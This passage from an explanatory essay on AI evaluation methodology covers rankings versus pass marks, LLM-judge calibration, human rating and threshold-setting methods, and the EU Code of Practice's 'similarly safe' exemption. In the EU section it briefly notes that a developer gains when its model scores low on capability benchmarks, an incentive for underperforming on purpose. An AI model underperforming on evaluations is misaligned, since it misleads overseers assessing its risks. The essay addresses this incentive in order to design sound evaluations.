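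The gaps between models were less stable than their order. When experts relabelled the images and allowed several correct labels for each, the gains from one model to the next shrank. The original scoring rule also gave each program five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as a perfect answer for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to absolute error rates elsewhere, but that the ranking was good enough for tracking progress in the field.

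This may not hold for language models, because their training data can differ. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, say that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. They cite one study for this, and "only" may be too strong. But training data plausibly matters, since a model that has seen a lot of material resembling one test will do better on that test than on others. In one of the ImageNet studies, researchers retrained six methods from scratch on a new dataset. The methods kept their order, but this doesn't show whether finished models would.

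The six models in the supportive-conversation panel come from developers who use different training data and mostly keep it secret. ImageNet also had an answer key, so its scores didn't depend on a judge's taste in prose. Because of these differences, the ImageNet results are a reason to trust the order of the models more than the level of their scores, but they don't show that the order from A to F would hold on a new set of messages. In the one comparison of this kind described earlier, between MT-Bench and MindEval, the order of the top three models was reversed.

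### Eight claims and how to word them

The table below covers claims that authors and journalists commonly make from rankings. The wordings about a new version and about progress need results the group doesn't have yet.

| Claim | What it assumes beyond the scores | Wording the group could defend |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B under this judge set | The lead is bigger than chance would produce | "On our 200 messages, our judge gave A's replies 0.3 marks more than B's on average. This lead is not clear once we allow for all 15 comparisons." |
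| A has more of the construct than B | The marks follow supportiveness, and the judge doesn't favour A by as much as its lead | "We expect people to find A's replies more supportive than F's, but nobody has rated them. We make no such prediction for A and B." |
| A is the best available choice | The panel includes every serious candidate, and the average mark reflects what the buyer needs | "A had the highest average mark of the six models we tested. We did not compare cost, privacy or suitability for particular users." |
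| The new version improved | Both versions faced the same messages, judge and settings, and neither trained on them | "Scored side by side on unpublished messages, the new version's replies averaged 0.5 marks more than the old version's." |
| The field is progressing | Newer models beat older ones on several tests that developers haven't trained for | "On three benchmarks of supportive conversation, this year's models ranked above last year's models from the same developers." |
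| A is safe enough | Someone has justified a limit on harm and measured the harm | "We did not test whether any of these models is safe for people in distress." |
| No model is good enough | Someone has justified a standard, and the test brought out the best each model can do | "No model averaged more than 8.4. We do not know what mark people would consider good enough." |
| A is twice as good as B | The marks have equal steps and a true zero | "A averaged 8.4 marks and B 8.1, on a scale whose steps may not be equal." |

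The prediction about supportiveness compares A with F because a modest preference for longer replies could produce a lead of 0.3 marks but would be unlikely to produce one of 2.5. The group should still run the checks for length and style before publishing it.

The claim that the top-ranked model is the "best available choice" can be false even when every mark is right. Suppose 160 of the messages come from fluent English speakers and 40 from people writing in a second language. Model A averages 8.7 on the fluent speakers' messages and 7.2 on the others, which gives 8.4 overall. Model B averages 8.1 on both. A clinic that mostly serves recent immigrants would do better with B, which scores 0.9 marks higher on second-language messages, but it would choose A if it followed the published ranking.

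A change in rank is poor evidence that a model has improved, because ranks also move when other models join or leave the panel. To claim improvement, the group needs to test both versions of the model in the same run, and it should ask whether the developer used the group's judge during training.

A single ranking also can't show that a field is progressing, because some model comes first every year, whether or not models have improved. But this kind of benchmark was originally meant to measure progress. In the late 1980s, after years of disappointed expectations, the US defence research agency DARPA adopted shared datasets with hidden test data to find out whether the AI work it funded was advancing. ImageNet served that purpose well because old and new models were tested on the same data and their order held on other tests too.

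The ratio claim fails because the percentage depends on how the marks are numbered. Model A's average is 42 percent higher than F's on the scale from 1 to 10. If the group renumbered the same ten marks from 0 to 9, the averages would be 7.4 and 4.9, and A's would be 51 percent higher, even though the replies were the same. Ratios do make sense for counts, so "A gave half as many replies with a factual error as B" would be fine if someone had checked the facts.

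"Safe enough" and "no model is good enough" both need a standard, even though the second sounds cautious. K-Bench's claim that "the tasks are not solved" needs one too. Such claims also depend on how hard the testers tried to get good replies, because a low mark may reflect the prompt as much as the model, as GPT-5's marks for holding back advice showed. For safety, an average can hide the replies that matter most. Even if people read all 200 of model A's replies and found nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

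### Is a ranking really the modest option?

Some researchers would object that this approach is too lenient on rankings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of AI systems' safety have no sound basis, even though they make only relative claims.

In an example medical trial, 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40 percent on the standard one. The claim that a larger share of the trial's patients survived on the new treatment is descriptive and indisputable. The claim that the same would hold for other patients is inferential and needs statistics. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative, and also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. "System A is safer than system B" is likewise an evaluative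 claim, even if the comparison looks modest.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities behind the two scores are worth comparing. Two-year survival on one treatment, for example, shouldn't be compared with three-year survival on another. AI evaluators make a similar mistake when they give one system more attempts than another. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and 10 percent of each model's replies are excellent. If A may write eight replies to each message and submit the best, it will submit an excellent reply to 57 percent of the messages ($1 - 0.9^8$), while B, with one attempt, will do so for 10 percent.

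The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that the scores really do measure those quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both misbehave in exactly half of their replies. A judge is right about 80 percent of each system's replies, yet it reports misbehaviour in 46 percent of one system's replies and 60 percent of the other's. The error rates behind these figures can be worked out:

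| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies that the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
| Good replies that the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Share of all replies flagged | 46% | 60% |

The judge flags the second system more readily, which is differential bias in the score model. A group that compared the judge's accuracy or its Youden's J across models would miss this, because J is 0.6 for both systems.

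Accurate scores don't help if the concept is bad. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining misbehaviour as using the word "hibiscus". A program could rank models on this without error, but the ranking would provide no information about safety.

Sühr and colleagues add a problem with comparing models trained for different things. MMLU, the exam benchmark, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A model trained on legal texts that gains 5 percentage points on law could lose 29 points on chemistry without its average falling, so it would keep its rank as a generally capable model. In psychology, a test has measurement invariance when it works the same way for every group that takes it, and Sühr and colleagues see no reason to assume this across language models. They still think leaderboards are useful for comparing models and driving research, as long as nobody calls the result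 a measurement of a trait.

I think this objection succeeds against "A is more supportive than B" and fails against "our judge gave A higher marks".

 It also doesn't make a pass mark any safer, because "A passes" needs a shared concept and an accurate judge too.

However, the absolute claim is sometimes safer than the ranking. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data on 4,242 American families to predict outcomes for the children at 15, such as their school grades and whether their household was short of money. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. The best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner for grades changed more than half the time. The results were therefore much stronger evidence that none of the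 models predicted well than that any particular team's model was the best.

That argument worked because the outcomes were recorded facts, the scale had a meaningful zero, and the models' scores were close to one another and far from 1. But Freiesleben and Zezulka say the results don't show that young people's lives are inherently unpredictable, because the survey left out things that mattered. Later interviews found, for example, that one child with unexpectedly good grades had strong support from people outside her immediate family. The research group's marks have no meaningful zero, so the group can't use the same argument to say that all six of its models are bad.

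### When somebody needs a yes or no

Knowing that A ranked above B is little help to a clinic deciding whether to use a chatbot at all. A busy manager may also buy the top-ranked model even if all six write dreadful replies. These problems are the best practical argument for pass marks, and a more careful ranking wouldn't solve them. But the clinic has better options than treating an unsupported pass mark of 8 as a fact about the models.

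A clinic without human ratings can set a provisional limit and call it a policy. AI companies already do this for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the policies that leading developers have adopted to keep these risks acceptable, and notes that developers may revise them as they learn more. A clinic could write, "We will not use a model that averages below 8. We chose this number as a precaution, without human ratings, and will review it in June." This statement can be honest even though nobody knows what an 8 means to a patient, because it only describes what the clinic will do.

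A limit like this is easier to defend as a reason to reject a model than as a reason to accept one. If 8 is too strict, the clinic goes without a decent chatbot for a few months, but if it is too lenient and the clinic treats meeting it as sufficient, patients get the bad replies. Organisations can also easily leave their own limits vague. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

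Evaluators can also refuse to certify any result, as Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) did in *Auditing the Audit*. They tested two models on five safety benchmarks to see whether scores changed when they should, and counted a result as confirmed only if it passed six checks. Two of the checks existed only as proposals, so none of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass, and their failure is not evidence about the benchmarks. The paper is still a useful example of how to word claims. After Li and colleagues dropped a planned human audit, they renamed their "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" the "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdrew every claim about construct validity that had depended on the audit, as their published plan required.

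Sühr and colleagues give a reason to take refusal seriously when they describe the risk of false certification. They argue that reports of language models passing the bar exam encouraged misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. They don't show that the lawyers had relied on exam results, so the example is only suggestive. Refusing to certify a chatbot may also leave some people worse off if nobody else is available to answer them at three in the morning.

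### No worse than an accepted model

The remaining option is to show that a new model is no worse than one that people already accept. This turns a comparison into an absolute conclusion:

$$\text{risk of new model} \leq \text{risk of reference} \leq \text{acceptable risk}$$

A benchmark can support the left-hand inequality. The right-hand one has to come from evidence about the reference model.

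The EU has a rule of this form. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. The chapter covers large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, which it calls systemic risks. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act and lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

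Under the chapter's basic approach, the provisional limit, each developer defines its own measurable risk tiers, explains why they keep the risk acceptable, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the model's risks are acceptable. But a developer can skip some of this work if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Sonnet together, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

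A new model has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in capabilities or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

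Lower scores are better here because the benchmarks measure what a model can do, and a less capable model can do less damage. A benchmark that is too easy makes the condition easier to meet, because two models that both score 100 percent look equally capable even if one is much more capable. A developer also gains if its model does badly. The code partly addresses these problems by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a wide enough safety margin and serious efforts to bring out everything a model can do.

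Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the reference model, because the benchmark comparison alone can't show it. The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

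If the reference model went through the full assessment, the case for the new model rests on substantial evidence, including the developer's own evaluations of the reference model and usually those of outside experts. If the reference model merely predates the chapter, the case may rest on little more than nobody having found a good reason to worry. That evidence is weaker, but accepting it probably doesn't create a large loophole for the strongest new models, since most of them would outscore any model from before July 2025 and fail the benchmark condition.

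The exemption spares the developer of a similarly safe model from having to use independent outside evaluators before release and from having to give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. The comparison thus replaces much of the outside scrutiny that might have revealed a mistake in it. The developer must still justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

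The research group could make the same kind of argument. Suppose a helpline has used model C for two years and has followed up enough users to be satisfied with how they fared. Model A leads C by 0.5 marks, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the judge rates A's replies at least as highly. The group would still have to rule out a judge bias large enough to explain the lead, and check separately that A doesn't give dangerous advice that C avoids. If both checks went well, it could write that A appears to be no less supportive than a model the helpline already accepts. That claim would depend on the helpline's records on C, so anyone who doubted it should check those first.

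## Collecting human ratings and setting a threshold

The helpline could consider model A because it already knew how model C's users had fared. Most research groups have no such records, so a group that wants to write "model A passes" has to ask people to rate the replies. Someone also has to decide what rating counts as a pass, and the group has to align its LLM judge's marks with the human ratings.

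### Which people to ask

A judge can agree well with one group of people and hardly at all with another. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers followed the same instructions to rate every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), the language model Qwen2.5 32B scored the same summaries. Across the four criteria, its scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

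The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so carelessness is probably not to blame. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and the crowdworkers' average rating had a reliability above 0.8 on all four qualities. A research group that checked only reliability would have accepted their ratings as a reference. The judge doesn't seem to be at fault either, because the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

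The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1 percent in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore useless for comparing systems, and depended more on which article the summary was about. The research group can calculate how much of the variation in its own raters' ratings the model accounts for. A low share would be a warning but not proof of bad raters, since the six models might really be equally supportive.

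None of this shows the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and saw each other's first ratings before the second round, which probably raised their agreement. Narayanan can't tell whether the gap comes from the people or the procedure.

The group should choose raters based on the claim it publishes. If it wants to say that people in distress find the replies supportive, it should ask people who have recently been in similar situations. Counsellors are better at assessing good practice, and clinicians at spotting dangerous advice. The group should choose its raters before it looks at how well they agree with the judge, or it may keep only those who agree with it most. It should also publish each rater's ratings, so that readers can see where raters disagreed.

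### When a rater can see it both ways

A single rater can also consider two ratings reasonable for the same reply. For example, a rater might find "Your mother would want you to be happy" supportive or hurtful, depending on what the grieving person's mother was like. If the form allows only one rating, the data won't show that the rater also considered the other reasonable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the choice of a judge. Suppose 65 percent of raters call a reply supportive and 35 percent call it unsupportive. Every rater may have been sure. Or 50 percent may have considered only "supportive" reasonable, 20 percent only "unsupportive", and the other 30 percent may have considered both reasonable and split evenly. Both cases produce the same counts, but 35 percent of raters think the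 reply could fairly be called unsupportive in the first case, and 50 percent do in the second. Asking more raters the same question wouldn't show which case is real.

Suppose the group is choosing between two judges, using 100 replies that people think could reasonably be labeled either "supportive" or "unsupportive" but call "supportive" when they have to pick. Judge X also accepts both labels but picks "unsupportive" when forced to choose. Judge Y accepts only "supportive". On forced choices, Y agrees with people every time and X never does, so the group would select Y. But X agrees with people when both labels are allowed. If a clinic wants to hear about every reply that might reasonably hurt someone, X would flag all 100 when allowed to give both labels, and Y would flag none.

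The remedy is to let human raters and LLM judges mark every answer they consider reasonable, or to add a "could be either" option and explain when to use it. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected using these fuller ratings. (An earlier version of the paper reported up to 30 percent, with eight LLMs.) The loss should be small on tasks where few items are ambiguous.

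The usual practice is still to pick the judge that best matches people's single verdicts. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) chose Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether AI companions behave safely because it agreed best with human annotations. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.95 out of 1. That is high, but it doesn't show how often the annotators could have defended the opposite verdict.

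### How experts set a pass mark

Ratings show how good people think the replies are, but not how good a model has to be. Testing bodies have several procedures for that, and they all rest on expert judgment. The best known takes its name from the psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. For the supportive-conversation benchmark, it could work like this:

1. Counsellors agree on a description of a borderline model, one that is only just good enough for people in distress.
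2. Working alone, each counsellor reads every message and estimates the chance that the borderline model's reply would be supportive.
3. The group averages each counsellor's estimates over the messages. The result is that counsellor's own pass mark.
4. The counsellors discuss the messages they disagreed on most and revise their estimates if they want to.
5. The group averages the counsellors' pass marks.

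Here is a small example with four messages and three counsellors:

| Message | Counsellor 1 | Counsellor 2 | Counsellor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Argued with a sister | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A parent died | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Hints at self-harm | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The pass mark is 0.80, so a model passes if at least 80 percent of its replies are supportive. Unlike the original pass mark of 8, this one comes with reasons that a reader can dispute. A reader could start with the last message, for which counsellor 2 may have estimated how a barely acceptable chatbot *would* handle a hint of self-harm, and counsellor 1 how it *should*. The counsellors ought to notice this difference during the discussion in step 4, although a confident speaker could also sway the others.

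If 10 of the 200 messages hint at self-harm, a model could answer all 10 badly and still reach 80 percent, so the group should set a separate minimum for those messages.

The bookmark method gives the experts less to do. The testers first estimate each item's difficulty from real results and arrange the items from easiest to hardest. Each expert then reads through them and places a bookmark at the first item that a borderline candidate would no longer be likely to get right. "Likely" usually means a two-in-three chance. The bookmark's position on the difficulty scale is that expert's cut score, and the testers take the median or average across experts. The testers could choose a one-in-two rule instead, which should lead experts to place their bookmarks later, but they may not move them far enough to produce the same cut. The method suits the research group badly, because the group would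 have to estimate the difficulty of 200 messages from only six models.

In the contrasting-groups method, experts judge real work instead of an imaginary candidate. Counsellors could read a sample of replies, without seeing the judge's marks, and sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. The group then compares the marks of the two piles and looks for the cut that separates them best. Suppose there are 100 replies in each pile:

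| Cut | Unacceptable replies that pass | Acceptable replies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 25 |

If both errors are equally bad, 7 is the better cut, with 25 errors against 31 for a cut of 8. If passing a bad reply is four times as bad as failing a good one, 8 is better, with a weighted total of 49 against 85. How the two errors compare depends on what happens to the people who receive the replies, so the counsellors' sorting can't be used to determine it. This method gives a cut for single replies, so the group would still have to decide what share of a model's replies must reach it.

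Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, recommend much the same for companies that use LLMs. A company should first decide how many errors of each kind it can tolerate, and then set the cutoff using outputs that people have labelled. The paper also lists a method that derives the cutoff without labels, from the average score and its margin of error. This method is hard to defend as a standard because the cutoff moves toward the average as the sample grows, so roughly half the outputs would fail however good they were.

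I think contrasting groups is the best starting point for most benchmarks of this kind, because the same sorted replies can also be used to measure the judge's error. Angoff's method is a good second check because experts set the standard without looking at any model's work.

### What an essay audit found about harsh judges

The counsellors' standard applies to their own judgments, so the group still has to find out how the LLM judge's marks relate to the counsellors'. In the most thorough test of this problem, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges from four providers score 2,377 student essays, three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had already scored, and only 11 judges scored these because one had become unavailable.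 Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, although the only proof of the date is a record that Sunkavalli controls.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human reference on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, so the two judges differed by 219 points. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by its correlation would not have shown whether it was harsh or lenient. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15 to 33 percent of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the two trained raters differed by about 1 percent.

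Other results from the audit matter for anyone planning to calibrate a judge:

- Severity didn't carry over from one setting to another. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge in Portuguese, but it scored the English essays well below the trained raters.
- Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges' order of severity nearly unchanged (τ = 0.89). Rewording the English one changed it a lot (τ = 0.56).
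- On two of the four English essay sets, judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. On a third, the pattern ran the other way. Adding the same number of points to every score can't fix either.
- Repeating a judge's scores made them steadier but not more accurate. The best judge came closer to a trained rater than the second trained rater did on only one of the four English sets.

Two of Sunkavalli's hypotheses failed. Correcting for severity didn't demonstrably change which judges agreed best with people, though the test could have missed small changes. Sunkavalli also expected a new version of a judge to differ in severity but agree with people as much as the old one did. Severity shifted in all five version changes, but agreement clearly changed too in four of them.

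Judges tend to let a general impression influence all their sub-scores, which measurement specialists call halo. A planned comparison suggested that the judges did this at least as much as trained raters, but a later comparison on the same essays pointed the other way, so the question is unresolved. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the effect, and the research group should do this if it wants to report warmth and safety separately.

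### What 100 human scores can fix

Sunkavalli then tested a simple repair, which was not part of the original plan. It adds the same number of points to all the judge's scores. That number is the human average minus the judge's average on some essays with human scores, called anchor essays. Amazon's Nova Lite scored essays 148 points too low on average, so its scores go up by about 148. With a pass mark of 600, lowering the mark to 452 instead would have the same effect.

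Nova Lite was the harshest of the cheap judges. These are the shares of all essays that it put on the wrong side of 600, with 100 anchor essays for each repair:

| Repair | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Add the average difference | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Match the average and the spread | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Match the whole distribution | 14% | 14% | 28% |

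The correction more than halved the errors, but part of the gain came from wrongly passing more students while wrongly failing fewer. It can't do better because Nova Lite's scores also differ from the human scores on which essays are good. A quarter of students still get the wrong result, which is far too many for an exam, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

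The 26 percent may overstate how inaccurate the judge is. Each Portuguese essay has only one human score, from correction websites that don't identify their raters, so some of the judge's apparent errors must be mistakes in the human scores. The English essays allow a cleaner comparison. In one set, uncalibrated judges wrongly failed 11 to 86 percent of essays, while a trained rater wrongly failed 4 percent by the same criterion.

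Averaging over 200 messages makes the research group's scores much steadier than the score of one essay, but it doesn't reduce the judge's severity, so the group needs the correction at least as much as a school does. In the audit, ten anchors gave most of the improvement. Averaged over the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The group shouldn't take all its anchors from one model, because a judge that favours model A over model F needs a separate correction for each. With 30 anchors per model, the group would need 180 human ratings.

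### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

If the judge only classifies replies as supportive or not, the group has to correct two kinds of error. Suppose the group now has 1,200 messages, and counsellors label model A's replies to a random 200 of them. The pass mark is the 80 percent from the Angoff example.

| Counsellors' label | Judge says yes | Judge says no |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive (150 replies) | 144 | 6 |
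| Unsupportive (50 replies) | 20 | 30 |

On the other 1,000 replies, the judge says yes to 81 percent. Taken at face value, A passes.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, is the formula that Fiedler applied to two models' exam answers. The judge's sensitivity here is 144/150 = 0.96 and its specificity is 30/50 = 0.60, so Youden's J is 0.56. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{0.81 + 0.60 - 1}{0.56} = 0.73$$

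A therefore falls short of 80 percent. The judge had approved 40 percent of the unsupportive replies, and this inflated its total.

Prediction-powered inference, the method that PPI++ refines, starts from the people's labels instead. Counsellors found 75 percent of the labelled replies supportive. The judge said yes to 82 percent of those same replies and to 81 percent of the rest, which suggests that the rest are very slightly worse. The estimate is

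$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{labelled}}) = 0.75 + 0.59 \times (0.81 - 0.82) = 0.74$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the share that people found supportive and $\lambda$ is the weight that the judge deserves. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, whereas PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise, about 0.59 here.

The two estimates are close, but their 95 percent intervals aren't:

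| Method | Estimate | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors' labels alone | 75% | 69–81% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 73% | 64–82% |
| PPI++ | 74% | 69–79% |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, then divides any error in those estimates by J. Halving J would roughly double the width of the interval. PPI++ is about as precise as using 300 labels without a judge, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 100 more labels would. That gain is modest, and a better judge would increase it.

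Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labelled replies aren't a random sample of the model's own replies, such as when the labels come from an earlier study. It then assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and Fiedler's biology test showed that this assumption can fail badly.

### Pass, fail or undecided

An interval also allows a third verdict, "undecided". In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. A program compares the answers with a key, so the benchmark has no LLM judge to calibrate. The verdict depends on the leading model's 95 percent interval. Models pass if the whole interval is above the threshold and fail if it is all below. If the interval crosses the threshold, the verdict is undecided and the benchmark needs more questions.

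GPT-6 Astra Pro led with 127 correct answers out of 137. (Five questions don't count toward the score, because the guidelines give no directive on them.) The interval uses Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one for shares near 0 or 1:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p}$ = 127/137, $n$ = 137 and $z$ = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 87.1 to 96.0 percent. It contains the 95 percent threshold, so the verdict is undecided.

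Epstein set the threshold at 90 percent before running any model, then raised it in September 2026, after seeing results, arguing that one wrong answer in ten is too many for rules like these. The reason is sensible, and Epstein discloses the change, but a reader can't know whether the reason would have seemed as strong if the scores had been different. The change doesn't affect the current verdict, because the interval crosses 90 percent as well.

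The test was also too short for its threshold. With a 95 percent threshold, a model needs 136 of 137 correct answers to pass, so even an excellent model's result would probably be undecided. With a 90 percent threshold, it would need 131. If GPT-6 Astra Pro kept scoring 92.7 percent, the test would need about 350 questions to show that the model falls below 95 percent. A group should calculate how many questions its threshold requires before writing them.

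Errors in the answer key could change the verdict for a score this close to the threshold. One question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The key came from a 2017 review, but the guideline changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong. Epstein has since corrected that key, but a single general practitioner wrote all the keys and nobody has independently reviewed them. If two of the leading model's 127 correct answers relied on wrong keys, its interval would end at 94.9 and its verdict would change to "fail".

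The research group can apply the same rule to model A. With PPI++, its interval of 69 to 79 percent lies below the pass mark of 80, so A fails. But the three counsellors' pass marks ranged from 75 to 85 percent, and three others might have produced a different average. Treating these three as a sample gives the pass mark a standard error of about 3 points. A's shortfall of 5.6 points then has an interval from about −2 to 13, which includes zero, so the group can no longer say whether A passes or fails. The group could avoid this by adopting 80 percent as a fixed policy and stating that it had done so, but recruiting more counsellors would be better.

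### How much the cutoff decides

A group should also show how its results would change with a different pass mark. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, did this for a benchmark of everyday digital work, such as comparing products or planning a trip. An LLM judge scores the parts of each finished piece of work from 1 to 5. A run passes if its overall score is at least 85 percent and no part scores below 3. These are the results for the 19 combinations of model and software on the main leaderboard, at five cutoffs:

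| Overall score needed | All runs that pass | Claude Opus 5.5's runs that pass | Rank correlation with the order at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 0.98 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 0.94 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 0.87 |

The order barely changes until the cutoff reaches 95 percent, but the pass rate depends almost entirely on where the cutoff is. The same runs could support a headline that agents complete more than half of everyday tasks or fewer than one in ten. The minimum of 3 for each part hardly matters by comparison, since dropping it would have let only five more of the 1,463 runs pass.

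In EverydayBench, two people rated 72 parts of the work, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.63 and 0.64). At least three people also worked on each task's criteria and had to reach consensus. These checks make the scores from 1 to 5 more trustworthy, but they don't justify the 85 percent threshold. To justify it, someone could run a contrasting-groups study, giving finished work to people who had made such requests and asking them which pieces they would use and which they would send back. The benchmark's existing outputs would be enough for this study.

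### When to use a threshold, and when to recalibrate

The research group can replace its ranking with "model A passes" once all of these are true:

- People whose judgment fits the claim have rated a random sample of each model's replies, and their ratings distinguish between models.
- Experts have set the pass mark by a published method, before seeing how the models scored, and the group reports what would happen at nearby marks.
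- The group has corrected the judge's scores separately for each model.
- The whole interval for a model lies on one side of the pass mark, after allowing for uncertainty in the human ratings and the mark itself.
- The most dangerous failures have their own limit, so that good replies elsewhere can't make up for them.

If human judgment can't serve as the standard for the construct, as some researchers argue about emotional support, the group can't meet the first condition and should stay with the ranking. Even if the group meets all five conditions, a pass means only that the replies meet these raters' standard, not that A leaves people better off.

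Calibrations go out of date, so meeting the conditions once isn't enough. The most common cause is probably a new version of the judge. In the essay audit, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched in the middle of the year would have seen scores fall steeply even if its students' writing hadn't changed. Recalibrating on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, with an error of up to about 13 points in most individual cases.

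To find out when this is necessary, the group can keep a set of replies with human ratings, have the new judge score them, and compare its marks with the old judge's. With just 20 essays, this check caught four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The group should store the old marks, since a provider can withdraw a model without much notice, as happened to Sunkavalli with Claude Sonnet 4.

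The group also needs new human ratings when it rewords the rubric, adds another language or a different kind of message, or tests a new model. The standard can also become outdated. When EverydayBench's judge scored the same finished work again 30 days later, the average fell from 69.0 to 61.4 percent because the web pages that the work cited had changed. Supportive replies won't become outdated that fast, but people's expectations of chatbots may well change within a few years. If the group can't afford new ratings when it needs them, it should withdraw the pass mark and publish only the ranking until it can.
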